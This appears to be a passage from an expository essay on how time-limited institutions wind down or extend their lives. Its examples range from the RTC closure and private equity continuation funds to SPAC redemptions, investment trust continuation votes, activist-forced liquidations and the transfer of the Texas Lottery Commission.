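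The other 1,300 employees had rights to jobs at the FDIC, where about 900 colleagues had already moved. A guarantee like this can replace a stay bonus. If the chemist knew that the county would hire her at the same salary the day after her charity closed, she would need no bonus and would have little reason to test wells slowly.

The guarantee shifted the cost to the FDIC, which was cutting its own staff from about 15,600 in mid-1993 to fewer than 11,000. The FDIC offered some permanent RTC employees a payment to leave if they didn't want to move to another city. In November 1995, seven weeks before the RTC closed, the FDIC (1995) offered many career employees incentives to retire or look for other work. In all, 940 permanent employees of the two bodies took buyouts, 14% of those eligible, according to American Banker's *FDIC Says Staff Buyouts Save $129M, Are More Humane*. Critics of federal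 buyouts said they mostly paid people who would have retired anyway. To the extent that this was true at the FDIC, it overstated its savings.

Gianni (1995), speaking for GAO in *Resolution Trust Corporation*, told the Senate that the RTC might have too few people left to correct errors in the data the FDIC would need to sell the remaining assets. Six months before the closure, most of the 1,300 permanent employees had no specific assignment at the FDIC, and Gianni warned that the FDIC could end up with too many people in some occupations and regions.

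GAO's *Financial Audit* later found the RTC's final statements reliable in all material respects, although its internal controls needed improvement. However, the FDIC reported those statements after taking over many of the RTC's staff. The audit also provides little evidence of how well the RTC kept its temporary employees. The fall in headcount doesn't provide much either, because it combines people whose appointments had lapsed with people who quit early.

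### Limits on bonuses in bankrupt companies

A bankrupt company may also need to stop people from leaving, but the money for their bonuses would otherwise go to its creditors. Its executives often help design the bonuses, and only they know whether they would really leave. Atlantic's leaders faced a milder conflict of interest when they gave senior managers at least 12 months' severance. The leaders cited research showing that senior people take longer to find work.

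In 2005 Congress restricted retention bonuses at bankrupt companies, after complaints that executives were collecting large ones while other employees lost their jobs and pensions. Under the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can't pay an insider, such as a director or officer, to stay unless a court finds that the person has a genuine offer from another business at the same pay or more, and that the person's services are essential to the company's survival.

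The Code also caps the payment at ten times the average that non-management employees receive for a similar purpose in the same calendar year. If those employees receive an average of $3,000 for staying, an executive can receive at most $30,000. If they receive nothing, the limit is 25% of any similar payment the executive received the year before. Severance for insiders must come from a plan that generally covers all full-time employees, and it is subject to a separate tenfold cap.

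If the chemist were an executive of a bankrupt company, her offer from the laboratory would meet the first condition. The survival condition is harder to meet when the company plans to close, even though it may badly need a few people in its last months.

Companies have found ways around the limits. Some offer executives an incentive bonus for reaching a target, such as completing a sale, and argue that it isn't a payment for staying. If the target is difficult enough, this may be better for creditors than a stay bonus, because it rewards finishing the work. Others pay retention bonuses before they file for bankruptcy, when no court has to approve them. In 2021 GAO reported that 42 companies that filed in fiscal year 2020 had awarded executives about $165 million in this way. It isn't clear from this total how many of them would have left without the money.

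## Investment funds with a fixed life, and how their deadlines get extended

A chemist who tests wells for a charity earns another month's salary for every month the charity delays closing. A private equity fund manager has the same incentive to delay, with far more money at stake, even though the fund's contract sets an end date from the start.

A private equity fund is a partnership that buys companies, tries to make them more valuable and sells them. Its investors, many of them pension funds and university endowments, promise money at the outset. The manager calls for it over the first four to six years and then turns to selling (Abuzov, Gornall and colleagues, *Selling to Yourself*, 2025). Most funds have a ten-year term. The model terms published by ILPA (2020), an association of investors in such funds, allow two one-year extensions.

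The end date matters because investors can't withdraw their money before then. Until the manager sells a company, its value is mostly the manager's own estimate. A sale replaces the estimate with a price and gives investors cash, which many are counting on to meet capital calls from newer funds. It also shows them how good the manager is before they commit to its next fund.

### What another year is worth

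Suppose a fund reaches its tenth year with $400 million of unsold companies, and the manager charges 1.5% of their value a year. The manager earns $6 million for each year of delay. Investors pay that fee and lose what the money could have earned elsewhere. If they could have earned 8%, the companies must gain $38 million in the year, or 9.5%, for the investors to break even.

Managers usually also receive carried interest, a share of the profits that they earn only if the fund returns more than about 8% a year. This should encourage them to sell, but it may not be enough. Suppose a manager is due $40 million in carried interest and values it 10% less if it comes a year later. A year's delay then costs the manager $4 million but brings in $6 million. A manager whose fund has done badly is due no carried interest, so it loses nothing by waiting, and prices might recover.

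Stopping the fee when the original term ends would remove most of this incentive. ILPA recommends this, according to Docs Diligence's *Negotiating extension management fee*, but managers don't have to agree.

Secondaries Investor's *Renegotiating the LPA* reports that some managers can extend a fund's term on their own, but more often they need the approval of a committee of investors or a vote of all investors. Most contracts don't cover what happens once a fund has used up its extensions. A fund that has reached its legal end still owns companies, and the same manager usually sells them.

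### Why investors agree to wait

Investors often consent to an extension because a rushed sale could lose them more than the extra fees. If buyers know that the fund must sell this year and offer 10% less, the investors in the example lose $40 million, which is more than six years of fees. Critics also worried that the Resolution Trust Corporation would lose money by rushing to sell its office blocks, but that agency could pass unsold assets to the FDIC, while a private equity fund usually has no successor.

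An investor who wants to leave on its own can try to sell its stake, but the manager usually has to approve the sale. These stakes generally sell at a significant discount because the buyer will know little about the companies.

Abuzov and colleagues model a fund whose manager knows whether a company still has room to grow, while the investors don't. In this model, investors should grant an extension if they think the manager will keep only the promising companies, and force a sale if they think the manager would keep any company regardless of its prospects. They should refuse extensions to managers who have no carried interest to collect. In practice, extensions are routine, which suggests that many investors consent for lack of a better option.

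Extending a fund's life may not add much to its returns. *Private Equity Drought* (2026), by the investment consultancy Meketa, cites research suggesting that US buyout funds have historically earned the vast majority of their returns in the first eight to ten years. This doesn't prove that selling late is a mistake, because the companies left at the end tend to be the ones nobody wanted to buy earlier.

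### How much money is past its date

For each dollar invested in private equity in 1994, investors still held about $0.20 worth of unsold companies ten years later, compared with $0.68 for each dollar invested in 2014. The increase is large enough that Abuzov and colleagues call the ten-year term "more aspirational than realized". Not all of it comes from delay, since a fund whose companies have grown will have more value left to sell.

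US funds at least ten years old held $348.5 billion at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as much as in 2015, according to PitchBook data in The Currency's *Private equity assets stuck in zombie funds are at a record high*. Some of that increase comes from the industry's growth. But MSCI's *The distribution drought in private equity persists* (2026) adjusts for this by measuring payouts as a share of assets. It finds that funds returned 12% in 2025, just over half the 20-year average. At that rate, and ignoring any gains, a fund would need more than five years to return half of what it holds.

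### Continuation funds

Managers can also keep a company past the fund's end date by setting up a new fund, called a continuation fund, to buy it from the old one. Investors in the old fund can take cash or "roll" their stake into the new fund, and specialist investors supply most of the cash. The old fund can then close on time while the manager keeps the company and continues to charge fees for it. The buyout firm TDR sold its stake in the gym chain David Lloyd to itself in this way after struggling to find a buyer, according to City AM's *Private markets suffer ‘reality check’ as fundraising dries up*.

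Abuzov and colleagues collected data on 472 continuation funds. Managers launched five in 2018 and more than 130 in 2024, worth over $80 billion, and continued at that pace in the first half of 2025. *Continuation Funds Come of Age* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives a lower total for 2024, $70 billion, even though it covers a slightly wider group of deals. Its total for 2025 is about $106 billion.

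The manager has a conflict of interest because it acts for both the seller and the buyer. Suppose an investor has a 5% share of a company that the old fund sells for $300 million. The investor leaves with $15 million, before carried interest. If the company was really worth $360 million, the investor has given up $3 million, and perhaps only the manager knew. The manager may prefer a low price if it puts its carried interest into the new fund, since it then becomes partly a buyer, or a high price if it takes cash. Ivashina, Mayer and Phalippou (2026) show in a theoretical model that the new investors can overpay for weak companies and underpay for strong ones.

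So far there is little sign that managers mainly use continuation funds to hide their failures. Abuzov and colleagues found that better-performing funds were more likely to launch one, and that the companies they moved into it had done about as well as those they left behind. Continuation funds' early returns look roughly normal, but most of the companies remain unsold, so these returns depend partly on the managers' own valuations. However, Preqin's *Continuation funds in 2026* (2026) reports that the original funds did better than the continuation funds where a comparison was meaningful.

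Only about 6% of investors roll their stakes into the new fund. Kastiel and Nili (2024), in *The Rise of Private Equity Continuation Funds*, find this puzzling because the investors have often known the manager for years, and point to conflicts of interest as an explanation. Some investors may also lack the time or staff to evaluate the deal. Investors have an average of about three months to decide, and Abuzov and colleagues found that more of them roll when they have longer. Deane and Robinson (2025), in *Continuation Funds*, add that investors often can't keep their old terms if they roll.

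Rolling differs somewhat from accepting an extension because it can mean new fees and a new contract. Even so, investors who can choose only between a delay and a forced sale usually accept the delay, while about 94% of those offered cash at a negotiated price take it. Investors' consent to ordinary extensions is therefore weak evidence that they want the fund to continue.

### SPACs and the right to a refund

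A special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is a listed shell company that raises money from the public to merge with a private company it hasn't yet chosen. The sponsor who sets it up usually has about two years to complete a merger. If the sponsor misses the deadline, the SPAC returns the money and liquidates.

In the meantime the money sits in a trust account. Rimon Law's *SPAC Transactions* explains that the trust can invest only in US Treasury securities, and that the SPAC can use the money only for the merger or to pay shareholders who redeem their shares (return them for cash). The sponsor of a $100 million SPAC typically puts about $2 million of its own money at risk. The sponsor also holds cheap founder's shares that are worthless without a merger, so it may prefer a poor merger to none.

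The deadline seems to make sponsors hurry. In the first quarter of 2023, when many SPACs from the 2021 boom were running out of time, the value of US SPAC mergers was 37% higher than a year earlier, although worldwide deal-making had one of its worst quarters in a decade. White & Case's *US de-SPAC & SPAC data & statistics roundup* (2023) attributes this partly to sponsors racing to close deals. A rushed merger isn't necessarily good for the shareholders who stay.

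A sponsor that needs more time has to ask the shareholders to vote for an extension, and any of them can redeem their shares at that vote. Suppose a SPAC has sold 10 million shares and has $100 million in its trust. If holders of 9 million shares redeem, they leave with $90 million. The extension can still pass, but the sponsor has only $10 million left to offer a merger partner. Shareholders who redeem can often keep their warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, so they can still gain if the share price rises above that price.

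Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC Statistics* counts 614 SPACs that went public in 2021 and raised $144.9 billion. About half of them never merged. BriefGlance's *Mercer Park SPAC Folds, Signals End of an Era for Blank-Check Firms* (2026) reports that 51.2% liquidated, which would be about 314. BriefGlance is a minor news site, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

The amount shareholders withdraw at votes varies widely. In Boardroom Alpha's data, they withdrew less than $10 million at 39% of votes, between $10 million and $50 million at 35%, and more at the remaining 26%. Range Capital's shareholders withdrew $99 million in June 2026 and approved an extension to March 2027, according to Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC Market Update June 26, 2026* (2026). A small withdrawal can mean that shareholders are content or that most of the money was withdrawn at an earlier vote.

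### Term trusts and continuation votes

A British investment trust is a listed company that owns a portfolio of investments. A shareholder who wants to leave sells their shares on the stock market, often for less than the assets behind them are worth. If a trust has £1 of assets per share and the share price is 80p, anyone who sells gives up a fifth of the value.

A term trust has a fixed closing date, which can help shareholders well before it arrives. If the trust is certain to wind up in a year and pay out £1 a share, someone who buys at 80p will gain 25%. Other investors will want the same gain, so the price should rise towards £1 as the date approaches. But if investors start to expect an extension, the price will probably fall back, and shareholders who oppose the extension can then sell only at the lower price.

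Many trusts have no closing date but ask shareholders at intervals whether to continue. Baxter (2026), in *Fund Focus*, writes that boards used to treat these votes as a formality, but shareholders have begun using them to demand changes at struggling trusts. The board of Aquila Energy Efficiency lost such a vote in February 2023, when 55.5% of proxy votes went against continuing (Martinez, *Aquila Energy Efficiency investors vote against continuation*). The directors then had six months to recommend reconstruction, reorganization or liquidation, so the vote did not itself close the trust.

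Large majorities for continuing are still common. Finsbury Growth & Income won its January 2026 vote with 97.2% support, although its manager had trailed the UK market for five years in a row (Caldwell, 2026, *Nick Train investment trust survives continuation vote*). Turnout was below 40%, according to Morningstar's *Nick Train Survives Crunch Vote After Overwhelming Backing From Investors*, so supporters held less than 39% of the shares. Some unhappy shareholders had presumably sold already.

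In September 2026, NextEnergy Solar Fund's shareholders voted on whether to discontinue the company, rather than whether to continue it, and only 6.83% of votes were in favour, according to the fund's *Result of AGM*. This was a special resolution, which needs 75% to pass, so opposition on the scale of Aquila's would not have been enough. The board had begun trying to sell the company in July, as MarketBeat's *What NextEnergy Solar Fund (NESF) Said on Its H1 Earnings Call* (2026) notes, so even shareholders who wanted cash had a reason to vote against the resolution and wait for a bid. An activist investor's proposal to wind down another energy fund failed only narrowly the same month, as Grice (2026) reported in *Gore Street Energy narrowly defeats Saba’s wind down vote*.

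Some boards let dissatisfied shareholders leave through a tender offer, in which the trust buys back shares, usually at a price close to the value of its assets per share. *US Solar Fund fights off shareholder dissent and survives continuation vote* (Maddock-Jones) reports that shareholders approved a tender offer when they voted to continue the fund. Two other trusts offered to buy back up to 100% of their shares in the winter of 2025–26. But *Edinburgh Worldwide board narrowly survives Saba vote* (Baxter, 2026) notes that trusts with large stakes in unlisted companies may be unable to do this, because they can't easily sell those stakes to raise the cash.

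### Whether opponents can leave with their money

| Type of extension | Can an opponent take cash and leave? | At what price? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extension of a private equity fund | Only by finding a buyer for the stake | Usually well below its stated value |
| Move to a continuation fund | Yes | One that the manager negotiates |
| SPAC extension | Yes, at every extension vote | A full share of the trust account |
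| Continuation of a UK investment trust | By selling on the stock market, or to the trust if it makes a tender offer | Often below asset value on the market; usually close to it in a tender offer |

Of these investors, only SPAC shareholders have a right to a full refund. A SPAC can promise this because it holds Treasury securities, which it can sell at once. If a private equity fund made the same promise, it would have to sell companies to pay investors who left, and the extension is meant to avoid that kind of sale.

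How many people leave also depends on what happens to those who don't answer. In February 2026 Franklin Global Trust wound up and offered its shareholders either shares in an Invesco trust or cash at a 2% discount. Holders of 96.3% of the shares moved to the Invesco trust, and Invesco called the result a strong endorsement. But that figure includes shareholders who made no choice and were moved by default, as UK Investor Magazine's *96% of Franklin Global Trust shareholders vote to roll into Invesco* (2026) reports. The result might have been very different if cash had been the default.

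The right to a refund makes an extension expensive for a SPAC's sponsor, but it also removes much of the opposition. A shareholder who is about to get her money back has little reason to vote against the extension, especially if she is keeping her warrants. Shareholders of at least five SPACs approved extensions in the second half of September 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha. At two of them, redemptions came to only $276,000 and $329,000, probably because shareholders had already withdrawn most of the money.

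## Shareholders who force a company to liquidate

Unlike a SPAC's shareholders, those in an ordinary company can't demand a refund or wait for a set end date. If the company has more money than it can use well, they have to persuade the directors to return it, or replace the directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders normally can't vote on a dissolution until the directors propose one, and the directors would lose their posts if it went through.

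The American economist Michael Jensen gave the best-known account of why managers might refuse to return cash to shareholders. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns more than its capital costs. Shareholders would rather have this money back. Managers gain from keeping it because a larger company gives them more power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates senior jobs for the people below them. A company that spends its own cash also avoids asking investors for more, which would give outsiders a chance to examine its plans.

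Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then consumption fell, which left the companies with high profits and too much capacity. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring, although Jensen cites estimates that each dollar the industry spent yielded 90 cents or less in value. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

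Jensen thought debt could solve the problem. Managers can promise a higher dividend and cut it later, but if the company borrows to buy back its shares, the lenders can take it to bankruptcy court when it misses a payment. A takeover threat can work too. Phillips and Unocal returned money under such a threat, and Arco did so voluntarily. Shareholders in the three companies gained between 20% and 35% of the companies' market value.

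Jensen presented free cash flow as one of about a dozen explanations for takeovers, and he accepted that tax savings on debt accounted for some of the gains. Not all managers hoard cash, either. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* notes that mature companies that distribute money to shareholders make up most of the stock market by value.

### Why a company can be worth less than its cash

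Suppose a company's only drug has failed. It has $100 million in cash, no debt and 10 million shares trading at $6, for a market value of $60 million. Closing now would cost $10 million and return $90 million to shareholders, or $9 a share. The managers want to spend $20 million a year for two years looking for another drug. If they find nothing, the company will have $50 million left after closing costs.

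The low price needn't be a mistake. If investors expect one of these two outcomes, and ignoring interest, a price of $60 million means they see a 25% chance that the company will close now:

0.25 × $90 million + 0.75 × $50 million = $60 million

An activist who buys at $6 and forces an immediate liquidation makes 50%.

The chief executive earns $600,000 a year, so closing now would cost her $1.2 million in salary if she couldn't find another job. It would also bring shareholders an extra $40 million. She would need to own 3% of the company for her share of that to cover her lost pay.

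Stock options may not help. Suppose she has options to buy shares at $8, and the search has a 5% chance of finding a drug worth $400 million. Liquidation would make each option worth $1. If the search succeeds, the company will have $60 million in cash and a $400 million drug, or $46 a share, and each option will be worth $38. A 5% chance of $38 is worth $1.90 on average, so she should prefer to continue. But continuing is worth only about $70 million on average to the shareholders, who would do better to take the $90 million.

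### Companies that chose to liquidate

Share prices usually rise when a company announces that it will liquidate. Later authors tend to cite *Voluntary corporate liquidations* (Kim and Schatzberg, 1987) for an average gain of about 14% around the announcement, in a sample of 73 companies. *The effect of voluntary corporate liquidation on shareholder wealth* (1987) also found significant gains in a sample of 37 firms that liquidated between 1970 and 1982. Selling only some of the assets has a much smaller effect. *The market for interfirm asset sales* (Hite, Owers and Rogers, 1987) found an average gain of 1.66% for successful sellers.

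A 14% rise may understate what shareholders gain, because investors often see a liquidation coming. If the company in the example had been trading at $79 million, its shares would have risen 14% on news of a $90 million payout, but that $79 million would already have reflected a 72% chance of liquidation. However, these samples contain only companies that decided to close, presumably because closing suited them, so they can't show how much shareholders would gain by forcing a reluctant company to liquidate.

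Mehran, Nogler and Schwartz (1998), in *CEO incentive plans and corporate liquidation policy*, studied 30 voluntary liquidations by industrial firms between 1975 and 1986. They found that chief executives' incentive plans influenced the decision to liquidate, and that liquidating increased shareholder value. Firms were also more likely to liquidate if they had more outside directors or if outsiders had tried to gain control. Few of the top executives later took comparable jobs, but at least 41% of the chief executives who "downsize", which presumably means taking a lesser position, came out better off.

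In *Preserving firm value through exit*, Fleming and Moon also list high insider ownership among the causes of liquidation. That fits the arithmetic of the 3% stake, but some executives may have owned a lot of shares because they already expected to liquidate. In *Corporate Insiders and the Death of the Firm*, Eyssell found that insiders were heavy sellers of their companies' shares before bankruptcies and heavy net buyers before voluntary liquidations, so the shareholders who sold to them before a liquidation missed the gain.

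Fleming and Moon also found that liquidating firms had little debt, which seems to contradict Jensen. Suppose the company in the example owed $85 million. Closing now would pay the lenders in full and leave the shareholders $5 million. A 5% chance of a $460 million company would be worth almost $19 million to the shareholders after repaying the debt, so they would want to gamble, mostly with the lenders' money. Debt can force managers to hand over cash from a profitable business, as Jensen argued, but once the business has failed, debt can give shareholders a reason to keep it open.

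### Attacks on closed-end funds

American closed-end funds are much like British investment trusts, and their shares also tend to trade below the value of their assets. An activist can buy the shares at a discount and press the fund to liquidate or to "open-end", which means converting into a mutual fund that buys back shares at full asset value. The fund's securities have market prices, so it is hard to dispute that they are worth more than the shares.

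Bradley, Brav and colleagues (2008), in *Activist Arbitrage*, traced such attempts at 142 US stock funds between 1988 and 2003. Activists targeted 3% or 4% of the funds each year in the early 1990s, but about 30% in 1999 and again in 2002. Bradley and colleagues think a major reason for the increase was that the Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed its rules in 1992. Until then, shareholders had to register with it before saying almost anything that might influence another shareholder's vote. After the change, activists were more likely to target funds with large institutional shareholders, who are easier to find and persuade.

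Although shareholders made more attempts to end funds, the number that liquidated, merged or converted each year stayed about the same. Managers often offered smaller concessions, such as a share buyback or a higher dividend.

The attacks still narrowed the gap between price and asset value. On average, a target's shares traded more than 20% below asset value two years before the attack and 5.6% below three years after it, counting converted funds as having no discount. Unusually wide discounts tend to shrink, so Bradley and colleagues also compared the targets with funds that had similar discounts but faced no attack. The targets' discounts ended up more than eight percentage points smaller. Among targets that stayed closed-end, however, the difference from similar funds was no longer statistically significant after two years. The smaller concessions seem to have narrowed discounts only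 temporarily, whereas conversion removed them permanently.

Some funds had a lifeboat provision, a promise to act if their discount stayed too wide. The provision has a clear trigger, but the fund does not terminate by default when the condition is met, because managers can still object to converting, and they often do. Only eight of the open-endings in the study began with managers acting on a lifeboat provision.

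In the model in *Activist arbitrage, lifeboats, and closed-end funds*, neither activism nor lifeboats make investors richer on average, because people pay more for shares when they expect to recover the full value. Activism can still help someone who already owns the shares when an unexpected attack begins.

### How managers resist

The directors of the Emerging Germany Fund, a closed-end fund, resisted converting it to an open-end fund for almost two years. In March 1997 the activist Phillip Goldstein proposed that shareholders should be able to sell at full asset value. Management opposed the proposal, and it lost by 3.6 million votes to 2.7 million. Early the next year the fund began paying out at least 10% of its assets annually. When Goldstein nominated himself and three others as directors, the fund withdrew the notice of its annual meeting and sued him and another investor, Ron Olin.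 Olin's firms kept buying shares, and by November 1998 they held 14.5% of the fund and had their own candidates for the board. Management then proposed the conversion. Shareholders approved it in January 1999, and the shares' discount to asset value virtually disappeared.

A staggered board would have given the managers more time. Typically only a third of the directors on such a board face election each year, so an activist has to win at two annual meetings to get a majority. Bradley and colleagues estimate that a staggered board added almost three years to the time it took to open a fund. A closed-end fund's portfolio can keep growing during that delay, but the drug company in the example would spend $60 million of its original $90 million in three years, leaving $30 million to return to shareholders.

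Directors can also adopt a poison pill, which makes it very expensive for anyone to buy more than a set percentage of the company, often between 10% and 20%. If an activist exceeds that limit, all the other shareholders can buy new shares at a discount. Suppose an activist owns 2 million of the drug company's 10 million shares, and the other holders each buy one new share for every share they own. The activist's stake falls from 20% to 11%, and each of its shares loses value. An activist with a smaller stake can still ask other shareholders to vote out the board, so a pill works best alongside a staggered board.

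Directors can also resist liquidation more gently by pursuing a new strategy. They may announce that they are reviewing their options, buy the rights to another drug or enter a different field, as the oil companies did. Some of these plans are good, but each also gives the managers work to do.

In a reverse merger, a private company takes over a listed one that has cash but no successful business. The private company's owners usually receive most of the combined shares, and their company gets the cash and a stock-market listing. Suppose the drug company merges with a private company that the two boards value at $200 million. The drug company's shareholders contribute $100 million and receive a third of the new company. If the private company is really worth only $110 million, their third is worth $70 million, which is $20 million less than they would have received in a liquidation. The private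 company would have to be worth at least $170 million for them to break even. Shareholders who dislike the deal can vote against it or sell, but a right to redeem their shares at full value, as SPAC shareholders have, would protect them better.

### When resistance preserves value

A liquidation is hard to reverse, so waiting for information can be worthwhile. Suppose the drug company has a second drug in a trial that will finish in six months and cost $10 million. If it fails, the company can still close and return $80 million. If it succeeds, shareholders will own $90 million in cash and a drug worth $100 million. With a 20% chance of success, waiting is worth $102 million on average, compared with $90 million for closing today. *Exercising real options* (Eliasson, Gao and Song, 2002) applies this kind of reasoning to voluntary liquidations, treating the right to close as an option whose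 owner must choose when to use it.

If the trial had a 5% chance of success, waiting would be worth only $85.5 million. The managers have a reason to overstate that chance, and an outsider can't easily tell 5% from 20%.

The evidence that resistance helps shareholders comes mostly from takeovers. Martin Lipton, the American lawyer who invented the poison pill, circulated a study of 38 hostile bids that target companies had defeated between 1973 and 1982. By February 1983, according to Lipton (1983), in *Takeovers*, 21 of the companies were worth more than the bidder had offered. He called the study a "definitive refutation" of the view that directors should stay passive when a bid arrives. But after adjusting for the time shareholders had waited, the number fell to 17 of the 38, or 45%. The stock market had also risen sharply in the six months before the count.

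A later study dealt with the second problem by comparing each target with what shareholders would have earned by taking the offer and investing in the S&P 500 index. Lipton and Robinson (1987) told their law firm's clients that a re-examination of the 56 companies had confirmed that resistance benefited shareholders, though they acknowledged that several commentators had criticized the original. The sample included only companies that stayed independent for at least a year after defeating a bid. Lipton's firm also defended companies against takeovers, so he had an interest in the result. Most importantly, these companies had working businesses that a bidder might undervalue. The argument that the market has misjudged a company is much weaker when the company holds little except cash.

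### Biotechnology companies with more cash than value

Many young drug companies raised money when share prices were high around 2020 and 2021. When prices fell and trials failed, some were worth less on the stock market than the cash they held. Kevin Tang, whose firm Tang Capital controls Concentra Biosciences, was one of the most persistent investors pressing for that cash. Concentra typically offers shareholders cash plus a contingent value right, which pays them more later if somebody buys or licenses the leftover drugs.

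Jounce Therapeutics, a cancer-drug company in Massachusetts, announced an all-share merger with the British company Redx Pharma in February 2023. Concentra then made an unsolicited cash offer. In March the board dropped the merger and accepted Concentra's offer of $1.85 a share plus a contingent value right. Jounce's shareholders got most of their money at once instead of a stake in another company's research.

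The directors of iTeos Therapeutics acted before shareholders could force them to. In May 2025, the company and its partner GSK gave up on their main cancer drug, and iTeos announced that it would wind down. In July it agreed to sell itself to Concentra for about $10 a share in cash, again with a contingent value right. Stopping spending early leaves more for shareholders whether the company liquidates or finds a buyer.

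Atea Pharmaceuticals refused Concentra's 2023 offer of $5.75 a share. Atea was developing a Covid-19 pill and had more than $600 million in cash, well above the value of the offer, so its directors could reasonably argue that the bid was too low. But a low bid was a poor reason to spend the cash, because Atea could have returned it to shareholders without a sale. The pill failed in a late-stage trial in September 2024, and the shares then traded well below Concentra's offer. Atea carried on with a treatment for hepatitis C.

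## What survives after dissolution: successor bodies and transferred functions

Most closures leave behind some work that somebody still has to do. When Concentra buys a failed drug company, for example, it promises the shareholders more money if anyone later buys the leftover drugs. The research has stopped, but somebody still has to look for a buyer and pay the former shareholders if they find one.

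Suppose a charity that tests wells for arsenic closes on schedule. Six things could outlast it. It may leave legal duties, such as a contract to retest forty wells near an old mine every year until 2035. The county could take over its general function of testing wells. Its assets go to whoever the charter names. Its employees may stay in touch or all join the same laboratory. Its records of contaminated wells will be useful for as long as people drink the water. Another charity might want its name, which the well owners trust.

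The charity has ended in any ordinary sense if the county takes the records, a hospital gets the money and the staff scatter, but if one new charity takes all six, the well owners may not notice the change.

### The Texas Lottery Commission

In 2025 Texas abolished the commission that ran its state lottery, but most of the staff stayed. The 32-year-old commission had come up for routine sunset review amid disputes over two jackpots. In 2023 one group won $95 million by buying 99% of the roughly 26 million possible combinations in a draw, with help from shops linked to couriers, companies that sell printed lottery tickets online. After the second disputed jackpot, in 2025, legislators accused the commission of ignoring money laundering and illegal online sales, according to The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025). The executive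 director and several other top officials resigned.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission made the milder criticism that the lottery's governing board was often passive, which left the agency without clear direction.

The Texas Lottery needed a new law to continue, and some legislators wanted to let it die. Those who wanted to keep it mainly cited the money it had sent to the state's schools, about $1.4 billion by July of that financial year. The Texas Tribune's *Legislature clears the way for Texas Lottery to continue* (2025) reports that a last attempt to end the game failed. The legislature declined to pass a sunset bill for the Texas Lottery Commission and instead passed a compromise bill that moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. A senator had introduced that bill almost two months after the filing deadline, according to The Texas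 Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (2025). The Senate passed it 31 to 0 and the House 112 to 27.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 3070* transferred nearly everything from the Texas Lottery Commission to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation on 1 September 2025, including rules, licences, open cases, contracts, property and unspent money. Every full-time post also moved to the department. References to the commission in other laws, where they concern the lottery or bingo, are now treated as references to the department. The acting executive director stayed on as an interim deputy director to run both the lottery and bingo. A month later, the state renumbered the chapters of the old rules, and the Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Lottery Commission Rule Transfer* lists the new numbers.

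The transfer ended only the commission's board, its name and its separate legal existence. The same law banned the couriers' online sales, tightened per-person limits on ticket purchases and required a yearly audit, but the legislature could have made those changes without abolishing the commission. Replacing the board was a reasonable remedy, since the sunset review had blamed it, but this was closer to a change of management than to the end of an organization.

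The move also strained the department, which had about 545 staff and gained almost 300 while its budget grew sixfold. It had already received 25 programmes since 2015, and a sunset review in 2020–21 had found that decades of taking on new or troubled programmes had stretched it. A default successor may end up with more work than it can do well.

The Texas lottery itself will now close on 1 September 2029 unless the legislature continues it.

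Transfers like this are common and make up more than half of the abolitions Texas counts from its sunset reviews. The large national counts by Lewis and by Boin and colleagues track organizations rather than functions, so they can't provide a comparable figure.

### Duties that somebody has to hold

Some duties can't stop on the closing date because other people rely on them. The Treuhandanstalt, for example, had accepted lower prices in return for promises of jobs in East Germany. Suppose a buyer got DM 5 million off the price of a factory by promising to employ 200 people until 1997. If nobody could enforce the contract after 1994, the buyer could keep the discount and dismiss the workers. Germany's government kept the agency going under a new name partly to supervise these contracts.

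The Resolution Trust Corporation had similar unfinished business, because its equity partnerships entitled it to a share of the proceeds from sales that could take years. But the FDIC, a permanent agency that already dealt with failed banks, could collect the money along with everything else it inherited, so the RTC did not have to stay open.

The United Nations had no obvious successor for its two temporary war-crimes tribunals, one for the former Yugoslavia and one for Rwanda, so it created the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1966* (2010) gave the mechanism the tribunals' jurisdiction, obligations and essential functions for an initial four years. The Rwanda tribunal closed in 2015 and the Yugoslavia tribunal in 2017.

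The mechanism still oversees the protection of about 3,200 victims and witnesses and the sentences of 40 prisoners, according to IRMCT's *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council*. It also helps national prosecutors and keeps the tribunals' archives. At a UN Security Council meeting in June 2024, a speaker complained that the mechanism's leaders expected its functions to last until 2052 (*International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals*, 2024). The mechanism was meant to be temporary, but some witnesses may still need protection then, since a witness who was 20 during the Rwandan genocide of 1994 would be 78.

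Not all of this work needs a court. UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, proposed cutting its staff by nearly 90%. The UN's central administration would take over the archives and the help for prosecutors. Judges would still decide a few matters, such as whether to release a prisoner or change a witness's protection.

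The tribunals' archives were one of the hardest things to place because they contain evidence that some governments would rather play down. Rwanda's justice minister wants the Rwandan records as part of the survivors' history. Tanzania, where the Rwanda tribunal sat, replied that they are already in a neutral place with modern facilities. Serbia offered to look after relevant Yugoslav records, while Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina raised concerns about access and transparency.

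### Whether the residual mechanism still exists

The Security Council was due to adopt a resolution on the mechanism in June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), but failed to agree on one. Russia's foreign ministry then declared that, without the resolution it needed to continue, the mechanism no longer existed. The ministry also accused the mechanism of manipulating statistics and using bureaucratic means to prolong its existence, in a statement carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија (*Русија*, 2026).

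Nine countries on the Council, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, rejected this on 28 July. Newsbeast's *Σύγκρουση στον ΟΗΕ* summarizes their letter. The countries cited a paragraph of the 2010 resolution under which the mechanism continues for another two years after each review unless the Council decides otherwise. They argued that the Council had carried out the review and hadn't decided to close anything. The UN Secretary-General took the same view and reappointed the judges.

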